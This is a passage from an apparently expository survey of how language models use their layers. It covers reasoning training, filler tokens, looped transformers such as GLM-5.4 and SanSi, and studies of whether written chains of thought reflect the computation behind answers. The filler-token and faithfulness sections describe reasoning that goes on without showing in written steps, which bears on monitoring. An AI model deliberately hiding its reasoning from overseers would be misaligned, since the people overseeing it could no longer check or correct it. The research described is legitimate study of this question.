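The evidence on reasoning training is the most consistent. Three rules, three datasets and four model sizes give 36 comparisons between a base model and its reasoning version. The reasoning version's effective layers end later in 10 comparisons, at the same layer in 12 and earlier in 14. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, they never end later. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better because they can reason over longer text. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, but the results fit the theory that written steps add serial computation that a single pass can't supply.

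The claim about size holds less exactly. By the cosine rule on HellaSwag, 17 of 28 layers are effective in the smallest base model and 44 of 64 in the largest, so the effective share rises slightly, from 61% to 69%. The KL rule on AIME gives a similar rise, from 86% to 94%, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge a mild upward trend on the logit-lens measures.

Size still adds something when the share of effective layers is constant, because a larger network has more of those layers and a wider state. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same family of distilled models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled size. Larger models solved harder problems, with diminishing gains, but didn't consistently need fewer tokens. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses a different measure to argue that a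 ninefold increase in parameters reorganises how a model represents reasoning, by an amount that depends on the subject.

### How far to trust the numbers

One result in the table is a clear outlier. By the KL rule, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model finishes building features on GSM8K at layer 1, 7% of the way through the network. For the same model and problems, the cosine rule gives layer 16 and the overlap rule gives layer 23. The KL rule gives layer 22 for the base version. The KL rule itself is a likely cause. It is triggered by the first drop below half the maximum, so a single very high value at layer 0 would be enough to trigger it at layer 1.

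The 7-billion-parameter base model's result of layer 11 on GSM8K is also odd, because its result is layer 16 on both other datasets. Taken at face value, the GSM8K result would mean reasoning training had deepened the model by five layers. Hu and colleagues say their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are simple and somewhat unstable.

The rules also give different estimates of how much of the network is effective. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K, they put the effective depth at layer 46, 57 or 59. The base and reasoning versions differ by at most four layers on the same test, so the choice of rule affects the estimate more than the training does. It is therefore hard to say what fraction of a network only refines. The comparison between versions is less affected, because each rule treats both versions alike.

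However, effective depth measures only where feature-building ends. Reasoning training could fit more useful steps into the first 40 layers without moving that point, and none of the three rules would detect the change.

The largest model Hu and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts designs. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* that such designs are associated with better use of the later layers, so the shares in the Qwen models may not carry over to them. The Qwen reasoning models also all learned by imitating finished reasoning, and large-scale reinforcement learning might change the network in other ways.

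### Models trained with reinforcement learning

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, come closer to that case, at a small scale. They tested base, instruction-trained, distilled and reinforcement-learning versions of both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off one layer at a time by setting its parameters to zero, and measured accuracy on GSM8K and on 500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset.

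The same layers were critical in all four versions: layer 23 of 28 for Qwen, and layers 15 and 18 of 32 for Llama. Removing one of them cut accuracy on mathematics by 60 to 80%. On trivia questions, removing any single layer cut accuracy by no more than about 30%. Reinforcement learning had improved the models without changing which layers they depended on for mathematics.

In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to work out how long 120 pages take. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model still wrote fluent steps and correctly found a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, but it then wrote that 120/0.4 is 2,400 instead of 300. By the cosine rule, the 7-billion-parameter models finish building features before layer 23 and then refine a prediction, so that refinement can evidently include getting the arithmetic right.

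Two narrower studies looked at where reinforcement learning changes a network. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) found that the changes in a 48-layer audio language model were concentrated in layers 40 and above. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on noughts and crosses, and found that training changed which features dominated the middle layers, while the decision was still made in the late layers. Neither result demonstrates extra depth, but the second shows that the middle of a network can change in ways that a measure like Hu's doesn't detect.

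The evidence most at odds with Hu's result comes from *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026). The paper used the logit lens to measure entropy, or how widely each layer's prediction spreads over the vocabulary. An entropy of 2.5 nats corresponds to an even split among about 12 tokens, and 5 nats to one among about 150. In the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. Meng and colleagues interpret this as longer deliberation. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

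A narrow prediction isn't necessarily close to the final one, though. Hu and colleagues tested the same base model and found that its logit-lens prediction stayed far from the final one until about layer 23, so at layer 10 the lens may have put high probability on a few wrong tokens. Reinforcement learning could also have changed the format of the middle layers, which would change the lens results without changing the amount of computation.

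Meng and colleagues also plot a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only on problems that the trained version got right and the base version got wrong, which could exaggerate the difference. Late settling is also only weakly linked to correctness. Among 8,000 sampled solutions from the 7-billion-parameter base model, a correct solution settled later than an incorrect one about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Still, favouring late-settling solutions during sampling raised accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of about 4 points, so late settling does carry some information about correctness.

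### Whether harder problems use more layers

Csordás and colleagues had also found no extra depth on harder problems. They compared difficulty levels in MATH and questions that chain different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues partly dispute this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), using a test whose difficulty they could set exactly. Each item is a short family story. In one, Kenneth's wife Stella has a son, Gregory. Gregory's son Jim has a brother, Adrian, and Adrian has a brother, Juan. The model has to complete "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with one word, "grandson", so it must work out the answer in a single pass.

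The stories had two to ten links, with 100 stories at each length. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every length. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B have had no reasoning training, so the effect doesn't depend on it. The result for Phi-4-Reasoning is shaky. On ten-link stories, its accuracy reached 50% in the middle layers and fell to 10% at the end, perhaps because the test left out the chat format the model was trained on.

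Curth and colleagues think that Hu's team missed the effect because the three benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, and because the measures average over every token in an answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, suggest why the averaging could matter. They applied a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer to four models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Words such as "the" and "of" became the top prediction in much earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. In an answer such as "New York City", the first token took more layers than the rest. A worked solution to a hard problem contains many easy tokens, so an average over all of them could obscure a few that need the whole network.

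Training can make a model use more layers for harder problems, but so far this has had drawbacks. Curth and colleagues trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories. When training changed only the attention parameters, the models reached their answers at the same layers regardless of story length. When it changed all the parameters, the models used more layers for long stories than for short ones, but they lost their general language ability and did badly on stories longer than those in training.

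Csordás and colleagues saw something similar with arithmetic. Small models trained from scratch used more layers for later steps of a calculation, while a fine-tuned Llama mostly didn't. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that must keep its general language ability can use only some of its layers for new computation. Reasoning training has to preserve that ability too, which may be why the layers in the Qwen models roughly kept their roles from pretraining.

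## Solving maths problems with the written steps removed or replaced

Reasoning training hardly changed how the Qwen models used their layers, which suggests that their gains came from the text they write. Researchers can test the role of that text directly by removing it, replacing it with something meaningless, or altering it partway through.

One competition problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, using four handcuffs. The written solution pairs the first tentacle with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, and the next with any of three, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, gets this right even when it has to give the number immediately.

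### Answering at once

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave 21 models problems like this one and made them answer immediately. The prompts contained ten example problems, each followed only by its answer, and then the new problem. For the Claude models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model could not write out any reasoning first.

Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of well-known competition problems without writing any reasoning, and solved the hard ones as often as the easy ones, which suggests it had memorised them. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 mostly easy problems that the model was less likely to have seen with their answers. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and most of the rest came from Hungarian high-school contests. Opus 4.5 solved fewer of these problems as the difficulty rose. Overall,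 it solved 45% without written reasoning and 91% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

Greenblatt also asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how many minutes each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME. With each problem printed five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 correctly answered about half of those it had estimated at three to four minutes. By this measure, its immediate answers match roughly three and a half minutes of a strong student's work.

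That figure is less reliable than it looks because no students worked the problems. Opus 4.5 estimated the times and also took the test. If it gives long times to problems that models find hard, the scale partly measures difficulty for models. Greenblatt himself doubts the estimates below half a minute.

The percentages don't depend on the time estimates, and they allow a comparison with older models. The arithmetic column covers generated expressions with five to seven operations.

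| Model | Arithmetic, at once | Competition problems, at once | After counting to 300 | With the problem printed five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 11% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 27% | 29% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 3 | not tested | 19% | not tested | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% | 37% | 44% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 45% | 51% | 51% |
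| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 39% | 46% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 46–47% | 53% | 54% |

Newer models can do far more maths without written working, but progress is uneven. GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, solved 21% of the competition problems this way, barely more than GPT-4o. We can't tell from the scores why the other newer models improved, because more layers, larger training runs, better use of the same layers and more practice on similar problems would all raise scores.

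Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave newer models arithmetic problems of the same kind. Answering immediately, Opus 4.6 solved 62% and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2. The researchers switched reasoning off through a setting, but they couldn't write the start of these models' answers or control how the provider ran the models. Single passes through the model may therefore not fully explain such a large jump. The same problem applies to GPT-6 Astra's mental arithmetic, discussed in the next section.

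### Meaningless text before the answer

The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, in which Greenblatt put filler text that added no information between the problem and the answer. The numbers from 1 to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots gave 50%, and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" (dummy Latin text) gave 51%. Chance alone would produce a gap like this less than once in a million tries.

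A reader suggested that the filler might simply prompt the model to take more care, so Greenblatt tested the explanation and the filler separately. Opus 4.5 scored 46% when told that filler was coming but given none, and 50% when given filler without an explanation. At least for this model, the gain came from the extra tokens themselves.

Earlier tests, including one with dots by Wei and colleagues in 2022, found no gain from filler. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the written steps of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model with dots on eight multiple-choice tests. Accuracy didn't rise on any of them and fell slightly on some. Greenblatt's results suggest that the models have changed, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o still gain nothing from filler under the conditions in which Opus 4.5 does. The earliest model with a measurable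 gain was Claude Opus 3, which did better when the problem was printed several times.

Filler also helped much less than written reasoning steps, adding about 6 points to Opus 4.5's score compared with about 45.

### Why dots add room but no depth

Every extra token, even a dot, gives the network another position to compute at. The layers above each dot can attend to the question and compute something from it, and the position that produces the answer can then attend to all the dots. But a dot is the same whatever the network has worked out, so it can't carry a result from a late layer back to the bottom layer, as a written step can. In the cup game, a row of dots would give the pairing method more places to store its results, but no extra rounds.

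In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a task to suit this kind of help. The network gets a list of digit pairs and has to say whether any three of them add up to 00 when the first digits and second digits are added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. With the inputs 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, the second digits give 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both sums end in 0.

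Four inputs make six possible pairs, and the network can use one dot for each:

- In one layer, each dot fetches its two inputs and adds them. The dot for 10 and 73 gets 83.
- In the next layer, each dot looks for a third input that completes its sum. For 83, that is 27.
- The final position then checks whether any dot has found one.

No dot depends on another dot's result, so the model can process them all at the same time. A longer list needs more dots, roughly in proportion to the square of its length, but no more layers.

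Pfau and colleagues trained small Llama networks from scratch, with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of twelve inputs, the networks with dots got every answer right. Those without dots made five times as many passes through the training data but reached only 66%, which is close to guessing on this task. To check that the network used the dots for computation, they froze a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer, letting it read some of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots it could read and reached 98% with 60% of them.

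To learn this, the networks needed some training examples with the pair sums written out in place of the dots, and these made up half of the training set. Networks that trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than networks without dots. When the written examples used a more natural method, in which later steps depended on earlier ones, eight of nine runs failed to benefit from dots. Pfau and colleagues expected language models to start using filler if ordinary text contained enough reasoning that can run in parallel. Newer models do use filler without special training, though nobody has shown that such text is the reason.

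Dots are also limited in theory. Pfau and colleagues explain that any reasonable number of dots leaves a transformer inside TC⁰, the fixed-round class, whereas written steps can take it beyond that class. Dots may still help with problems inside it. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives an example of how much less efficient dots can be than written steps, for an idealised transformer whose attention heads each read a single position. To decide whether a string contains an even number of ones, this transformer needs about as many written steps as the string has symbols, but a number of dots that grows faster than any power of the string's length. Real attention heads can mix many positions, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them, but in an experiment dots didn't help a trained transformer handle longer strings either.

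### What happens at the filler positions

If filler gives a network more places to work, the work should show up there. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for it in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one of their tasks the model solves a chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and then has to give 3da − 79. The chain is

51 → 102 → 81 → 243 → 164

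Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The problem is serial, but its four small operations fit easily into a network with some 60 layers. The models probably had enough depth without filler and failed for some other reason, such as not getting the right values to the right place in time.

With the logit lens, Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate values at the filler positions. These appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, with early values in earlier layers and the answer in late ones. When the model wrote real steps instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. So the filler run looked like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, as the theory would predict. The comparison covers one task and rests on reading a chart by eye, and they don't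 claim that the two methods are different algorithms.

Another task requires the model to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, it had usually recalled both numbers but failed to add them, since both were still readable at the filler positions but their sum was not.

The model may not use a value even if it is readable. To test whether it does, the team ran the model on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and replaced the cached keys and values at the dots with those from a question about a different fact. The answer to the other question rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The model's answer therefore depends partly on the keys and values at the dots.

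Baherwani and colleagues found a case that this account doesn't cover. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication and blocked the filler tokens from attending to any earlier tokens. Some of the gain from filler remained, even though the filler could no longer hold information about the question. They suggest that the extra tokens may have changed how the model spread its attention, or shifted the positions of later tokens.

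They also tried 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind depended on the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt most with no examples helped most with ten. Among 13 models that counted to 100 before answering, Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication, DeepSeek V3.2 gained only on multiplication, and GLM-5 showed no reliable gain on either. In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 32%. Filler clearly affects many recent models, but a gain from filler doesn't by itself prove hidden reasoning about the problem.

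### Cutting short or corrupting the steps

A model may also write real steps without needing them. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 on their 175-billion-parameter model, whose chains of thought were about four sentences long. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, asked for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the full chain. The sensitivity score in this table is 0 if cutting never changes the answer, and rises as the answer changes more often.

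| Test | Correct without steps | Correct with steps | Sensitivity to cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil-service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (everyday descriptions) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
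| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On the three science tests, the written steps changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so a model can depend on its steps without benefiting much from them.

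The team also inserted mistakes into the model's written steps. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2% own at least four. The team changed the 24% to 20%. The model continued from there and got 6%, which wasn't among the choices, so it picked 4.67%. Here the model clearly followed its written steps, including the mistake. The tests ranked in almost the same order as before.

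Larger models relied on the steps less. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models also relied on the steps less when the sums were easier. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) similarly reported that models needed relatively little of a chain of reasoning to reach their final answer.

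These models predate reasoning models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The more recent *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looked for the point in a chain after which further steps barely affect the answer. On GSM8K, that was step 5 of 6. On PrOntoQA, a logic test, it was between steps 11 and 16 of 16, depending on the model. So most of each chain affected the answer. In one Gemma model, the late steps interfered with an answer the model had already worked out correctly. These chains are very short, and it is unclear whether the same proportions hold for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

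### How far ahead a model has planned

Steps could also be unnecessary if the model settles on its answer before it starts to write. Earlier studies had found signs of this, as they could predict the answer or the number of steps to come from the model's internal state at the start of a chain. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on twelve kinds of task in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*. For each layer, they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's state at any point in its reasoning. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote shorter, more decisive chains, which gave them the best chance of detecting any planning.

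One task, Parity, was to count how often a digit occurs in a list and say whether the total is even or odd. Guessing gives 50%. These are the average probabilities that the probe gave to the right answer near the end of the count:

| Model | Four steps before the end | Three | Two | One | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model | 49% | 51% | 51% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 52% | 51% | 94% | 97% |

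The probe did no better than chance until almost the end of the count. A second task, Cycle, gives the model a list of one-way links that form either one large ring or two smaller ones, and the model must decide whether a route leads from one point to another. Again, the probe could detect the answer only after the model had written out a whole path or ring.

On common-sense questions, by contrast, the probe often did better than chance within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a vague gist, because these early predictions were less accurate than the same model's answers when it skipped the reasoning. If the model had already worked out the answers, the early predictions should have been at least as accurate.

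Some of the early signs of planning also had a simpler explanation. The probe could predict the length of the reasoning on Parity, but that length depends on the length of the list, which is available from the model's input. The probe predicted poorly on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path.

A probe can only detect what it was trained to detect, so these results don't rule out a plan in some other form. But the models also scored close to chance on Parity and Cycle without written steps, which is further evidence against a plan.

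### Which tasks need the steps

The model relies on its written steps in tasks that need many dependent operations and for which it has learned no shortcut. Parity and Cycle are the clearest cases, because the model can't produce the answer without the steps, and the answer can't be read from its internal state until the steps are nearly complete. AQuA's algebra problems come next, since the steps bring a 15-point gain and the answers change when the steps do. HellaSwag is at the other end, since the steps made the 2023 model worse.

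On school science and many common-sense questions, the model could often have given the same answer without writing out the steps. Xu and colleagues therefore stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after five tokens whenever the probe was already confident, and made it answer at once. This cut the reasoning short on 16% of the common-sense questions and 12% of the MMLU questions, but on none of the Parity problems. Accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points. Even on the common-sense questions, the probe was confident in only a minority of cases, and written reasoning usually raised the model's accuracy on the other tasks too.

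Competition maths falls in between. Opus 4.5 can solve nearly half of Greenblatt's problems without written steps, but needs them for most of the others. GPT-4 could solve only 17% of the same problems without written steps, so at least a quarter of the problems needed them in 2023 and no longer do.

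## Running the same layers twice in GLM-5.4

Unlike a dot, a written step carries the result of a late layer back to the bottom of the network. The network can also do this without writing anything, by running some of its layers again on their own output before it picks a token. A network built this way is called a looped transformer, and researchers call the depth it gains from the repeated layers recurrent depth. On 23 November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.4, a flagship model that runs 28 of its layers twice in each forward pass. Looping bears directly on question (b), whether each pass computes more deeply, because it adds depth to a pass by construction, unlike reasoning training.

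### What a second loop adds

The same parameters can do more when they run again. Suppose a question asks for the country of somebody's birthplace, and layers 10 to 15 store which country a city is in (the layer numbers are invented). If the network only works out the birthplace at layer 18, those layers have already run, and the later ones may not store the fact. If layers 8 to 20 run twice, the state that contains the birthplace goes back in at layer 8, and layers 10 to 15 can retrieve the country in the second loop.

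Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, write the loop as

h(t) = N(F(h(t−1)))

where h(0) is the list of embeddings, F is the stack of looped layers, N is a step that rescales the numbers, and t counts the loops. F has the same parameters every time. Running the stack R times therefore takes R times the arithmetic and adds no parameters.

Reusing layers goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied one layer repeatedly and let each position in the text stop after a different number of passes. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, has a few ordinary layers at the bottom and top and loops four layers in between. Its developers varied the number of loops during training, so a user can choose how many to run. Ouro, from the same year, runs its whole stack four times. Its developers report that the 1.4-billion-parameter version solved 65% of the 2024 AIME problems with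 one attempt each, compared with 32% for Qwen3-1.7B and 61% for Qwen3-4B. The three models also differ in their training data, so the differences in score can't be attributed to looping alone.

Looping has stayed rare in large models because the extra arithmetic usually helps more when used elsewhere. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Loop the Loopies!* that, given N times the pretraining compute, a model with N times the parameters tends to beat one that loops N times. They claim that their two looped mixture-of-experts models are exceptions and do substantially better than ordinary transformers trained with the same compute, including one with 30 billion parameters. The larger looped model has 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active.

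### What Z.ai reports

Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones at equal compute, according to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The company therefore took GLM-5, its existing ordinary model, and continued its training with 28 of the layers running twice.

Z.ai first tried running the same layers twice on a model with 30 billion parameters, which raised the total training compute by about 10%. An article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"*, reports that the model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 19.17 to 30.42. Those scores would match 46 and 73 correct answers out of 240, or eight attempts at each of the year's 30 problems. The gain is large for 10% more compute, but it was measured on a single small exam.

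Z.ai claims that the full-size model, with about 750 billion parameters, is as intelligent as models with 2 to 3 trillion. GLM-5.2, a later version of GLM-5, has 78 layers according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware. If GLM-5.4 has the same stack, the 28 repeated layers bring one pass to 106 layers, which is 36% more. Its opaque serial depth should grow by about the same percentage. At the 22% annual growth that Redwood Research found for open models, that increase would take roughly a year and a half.

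Z.ai is claiming, in effect, that about a third more arithmetic per token improves the model as much as three to four times the parameters would. The company doesn't expect that to hold for every task. OhmyNews quotes it as saying that tasks that rely on memory gain from more parameters, while reasoning tasks gain from more effective computation. Z.ai reports the largest improvements in mathematics, scientific reasoning and long documents.

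Z.ai also reports that GLM-5.4 used 10 to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, which attributes this to part of the computation moving from the written chain into the loops. But because each token takes 36% more layer runs, an answer still takes roughly 17 to 22% more arithmetic.

Z.ai admits that the model sometimes reasons and rechecks itself for far too long. A model can get stuck on a long job even if it writes less on most exam questions. One of the first outside reviews, 钛媒体's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, appeared four days after the launch under a headline that says the model thinks a lot and works slowly. That is one reviewer's experience, but it matches Z.ai's warning.

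None of these claims had independent support at launch. Z.ai hadn't published full benchmark tables, and it was holding back the weights (the model's parameters) until it finished its safety work. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* reports that Z.ai opened paid access for developers on 2 December, at the same price as the previous model. That access makes outside testing much easier.

### Following a chain of liars

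Gan and colleagues ran the kind of test that Z.ai's announcement lacks, on much smaller models. Their looped model, SanSi, chooses between given options without writing any text, so written steps can't help it. They built it by freezing the parameters of Ouro-1.4B and training a small set of additional ones. SanSi runs the 24 layers eight times and gives an answer after every loop. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on the same 12,800 examples.

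One task is a chain of statements about who is lying. For example, Omar is honest, Bert says Omar tells the truth, and Ben says Bert lies. Bert is then truthful, so Ben is lying. The answer depends only on whether the number of accusations in the chain is odd or even. But each puzzle also contains as many irrelevant steps as relevant ones, so the network has to find the relevant accusations rather than count them all.

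The team trained on chains of up to eight steps and tested on chains of up to sixteen, with 120 puzzles at each length. Guessing gets 50% right, and they say a model "holds" a length if it gets at least 75% right at that length and every shorter one.

- After one loop, SanSi held 3 steps.
- After two loops, it held 6.
- After four loops, it held 11, which is longer than any chain it had trained on.

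Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which has three times as many parameters as SanSi, could handle only 3 steps in its single pass. On chains of 9 to 16 steps it scored exactly 50%, while SanSi scored 72.6% after eight loops. After four times as much training, Qwen3.5-4B could handle 5 steps, but it still scored no better than chance on the longer chains.

In the other task, a version of the cup game, five people swap objects in pairs, and the model has to say who ends up with a particular object. SanSi tracked 2 changes of hands after one loop, 3 after two and 9 after eight. Qwen3.5-4B again tracked 3.

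On the liar chains, the reach grew roughly linearly with the number of loops, by about three statements per loop at first. A network that had learned to combine steps in pairs would have doubled its reach with every round, and 24 layers are enough for many rounds. So these models seem to have learned to follow the chain a few steps at a time, and running the layers again is a direct way for such a network to get further.

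SanSi is still far from solving the longest chains, with 72.6% accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B had to answer immediately, and could probably have followed most of these chains if it had been allowed to write them out. The test therefore compares loops with extra parameters, but not with written steps.

### Loops against parameters on ordinary questions

Most questions don't consist of sixteen dependent steps. Gan and colleagues also tested their models on 10,027 decisions from 59 sources, including classification, logic, long documents and general knowledge. The last column gives computing time as a multiple of one loop of Ouro-1.4B.

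| Model | Parameters | Loops | Accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, trained for one loop | 1.4 billion | 1 | 58.6% | 1.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 1 | 58.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9 billion | 1 | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.2 billion | 1 | 73.8% | 2.4 |
| SanSi after two loops | 1.4 billion | 2 | 66.9% | 1.9 |
| SanSi after three loops | 1.4 billion | 3 | 70.4% | 2.9 |
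| SanSi after eight loops | 1.4 billion | 8 | 72.0% | 7.7 |
| SanSi-2.6B after eight loops | 2.7 billion | 8 | 75.8% | 14.8 |

SmolLM2-1.7B has the same width and number of layers as SanSi, so the 13.5-point gap between them is a fair measure of what the loops add. Ouro with a single loop does no better than SmolLM2, so Ouro's earlier training doesn't explain the gap.

In SanSi, the second loop brought 62% of the total gain, and the third raised that share to 88%. From the fifth loop on, the loops spoiled about as many correct answers as they fixed wrong ones.

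Looping saves memory but uses computing time inefficiently. Qwen3.5-4B scored 1.8 points higher than SanSi in less than a third of the time, but it needed 12.9 gigabytes of memory in the test, while SanSi needed 6.2.

SanSi still trails Qwen3.5-4B on knowledge questions and questions with uncertain evidence, but the two are level on multi-step reasoning. This roughly matches Z.ai's account, in which parameters store facts and computation uses them. Loops did help SanSi on knowledge questions, by 17.6 points over SmolLM2, but only with facts the model already stored. On one science question that Qwen3.5-4B got right, SanSi was wrong after every loop and at least 96% confident in its answer.

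The table also gives a rough check on Z.ai's claim that looping part of the stack makes its model equivalent to one with about three to four times the parameters, or 2 to 3 trillion. With two loops of its entire stack, SanSi matched Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 1.4 times its parameters. This comparison understates SanSi's gain because Qwen3.5-2B comes from a newer and stronger family than Ouro, and large models may gain more from looping than small ones. On this evidence, Z.ai's claim looks plausible for mathematics but too high for everything else.

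### Adding loops to a finished model

The results from Gan and colleagues seem to contradict what Z.ai did. Gan's team used two methods to add loops to SmolLM2, which had never looped in pretraining. After eight loops it scored 33.5% with one method and 58.3% with the other, compared with 58.4% without loops. They conclude that the benefit depends on pretraining the model to loop.

Other researchers ran some layers a second time, without retraining, in models from seven open families, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, and tested 45 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gains they highlight are between 2 and 3 points, such as 2.6 points for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. These gains were strongest on knowledge questions, although Z.ai's account implies they should be weakest there. They are also the best few of 45 results, so they overstate the typical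 gain.

The amount of retraining may explain much of the disagreement. Gan and colleagues trained SmolLM2 for 1,000 steps of 16 examples each. Z.ai's conversion of its 30-billion-parameter model took about 10% of a full training run, which is far more. In the second loop, the layers receive their own output as input, which they weren't originally trained on, so they need more training to adjust to it.

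Gates can also make the change gentler. The models in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) use them in the second and later loops, where each gate is a trained number that multiplies whatever a layer adds to the running state. The first loop has no gates and runs exactly like an ordinary network. With all gates at zero, the later loops would change nothing, so training can raise the gates from there as far as that helps.

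### What loops can replace

In theory, loops and written steps add different amounts of depth. A network that always runs two loops is equivalent to a longer network with a fixed number of layers, some of which share parameters. So the limits on one-pass answers from the cup game still apply to it. It stays in the fixed-round class TC⁰, and if that class is smaller than NC¹, there is a game length at which it must fail to track five cups.

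The limits change if the number of loops can grow with the problem. About log₂ n loops are enough to follow n swaps, because each loop can do one round of pairing. Repeated squaring has no known shortcut of this kind when the factorisation of the modulus is secret. Each loop contains a fixed number of layers, so the number of loops would need to grow roughly in proportion to the number of squarings. Written steps can reach that number, since a model can write thousands of tokens.

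Today's loops can't add nearly as much depth as writing can. The second loop of GLM-5.4 adds about 36% to the depth of a pass, whereas writing 1,000 tokens can lengthen the longest chain a thousandfold. SanSi also got worse when it ran more loops than it had trained for, with its score falling from 72.0% after eight loops to 70.1% after sixteen.

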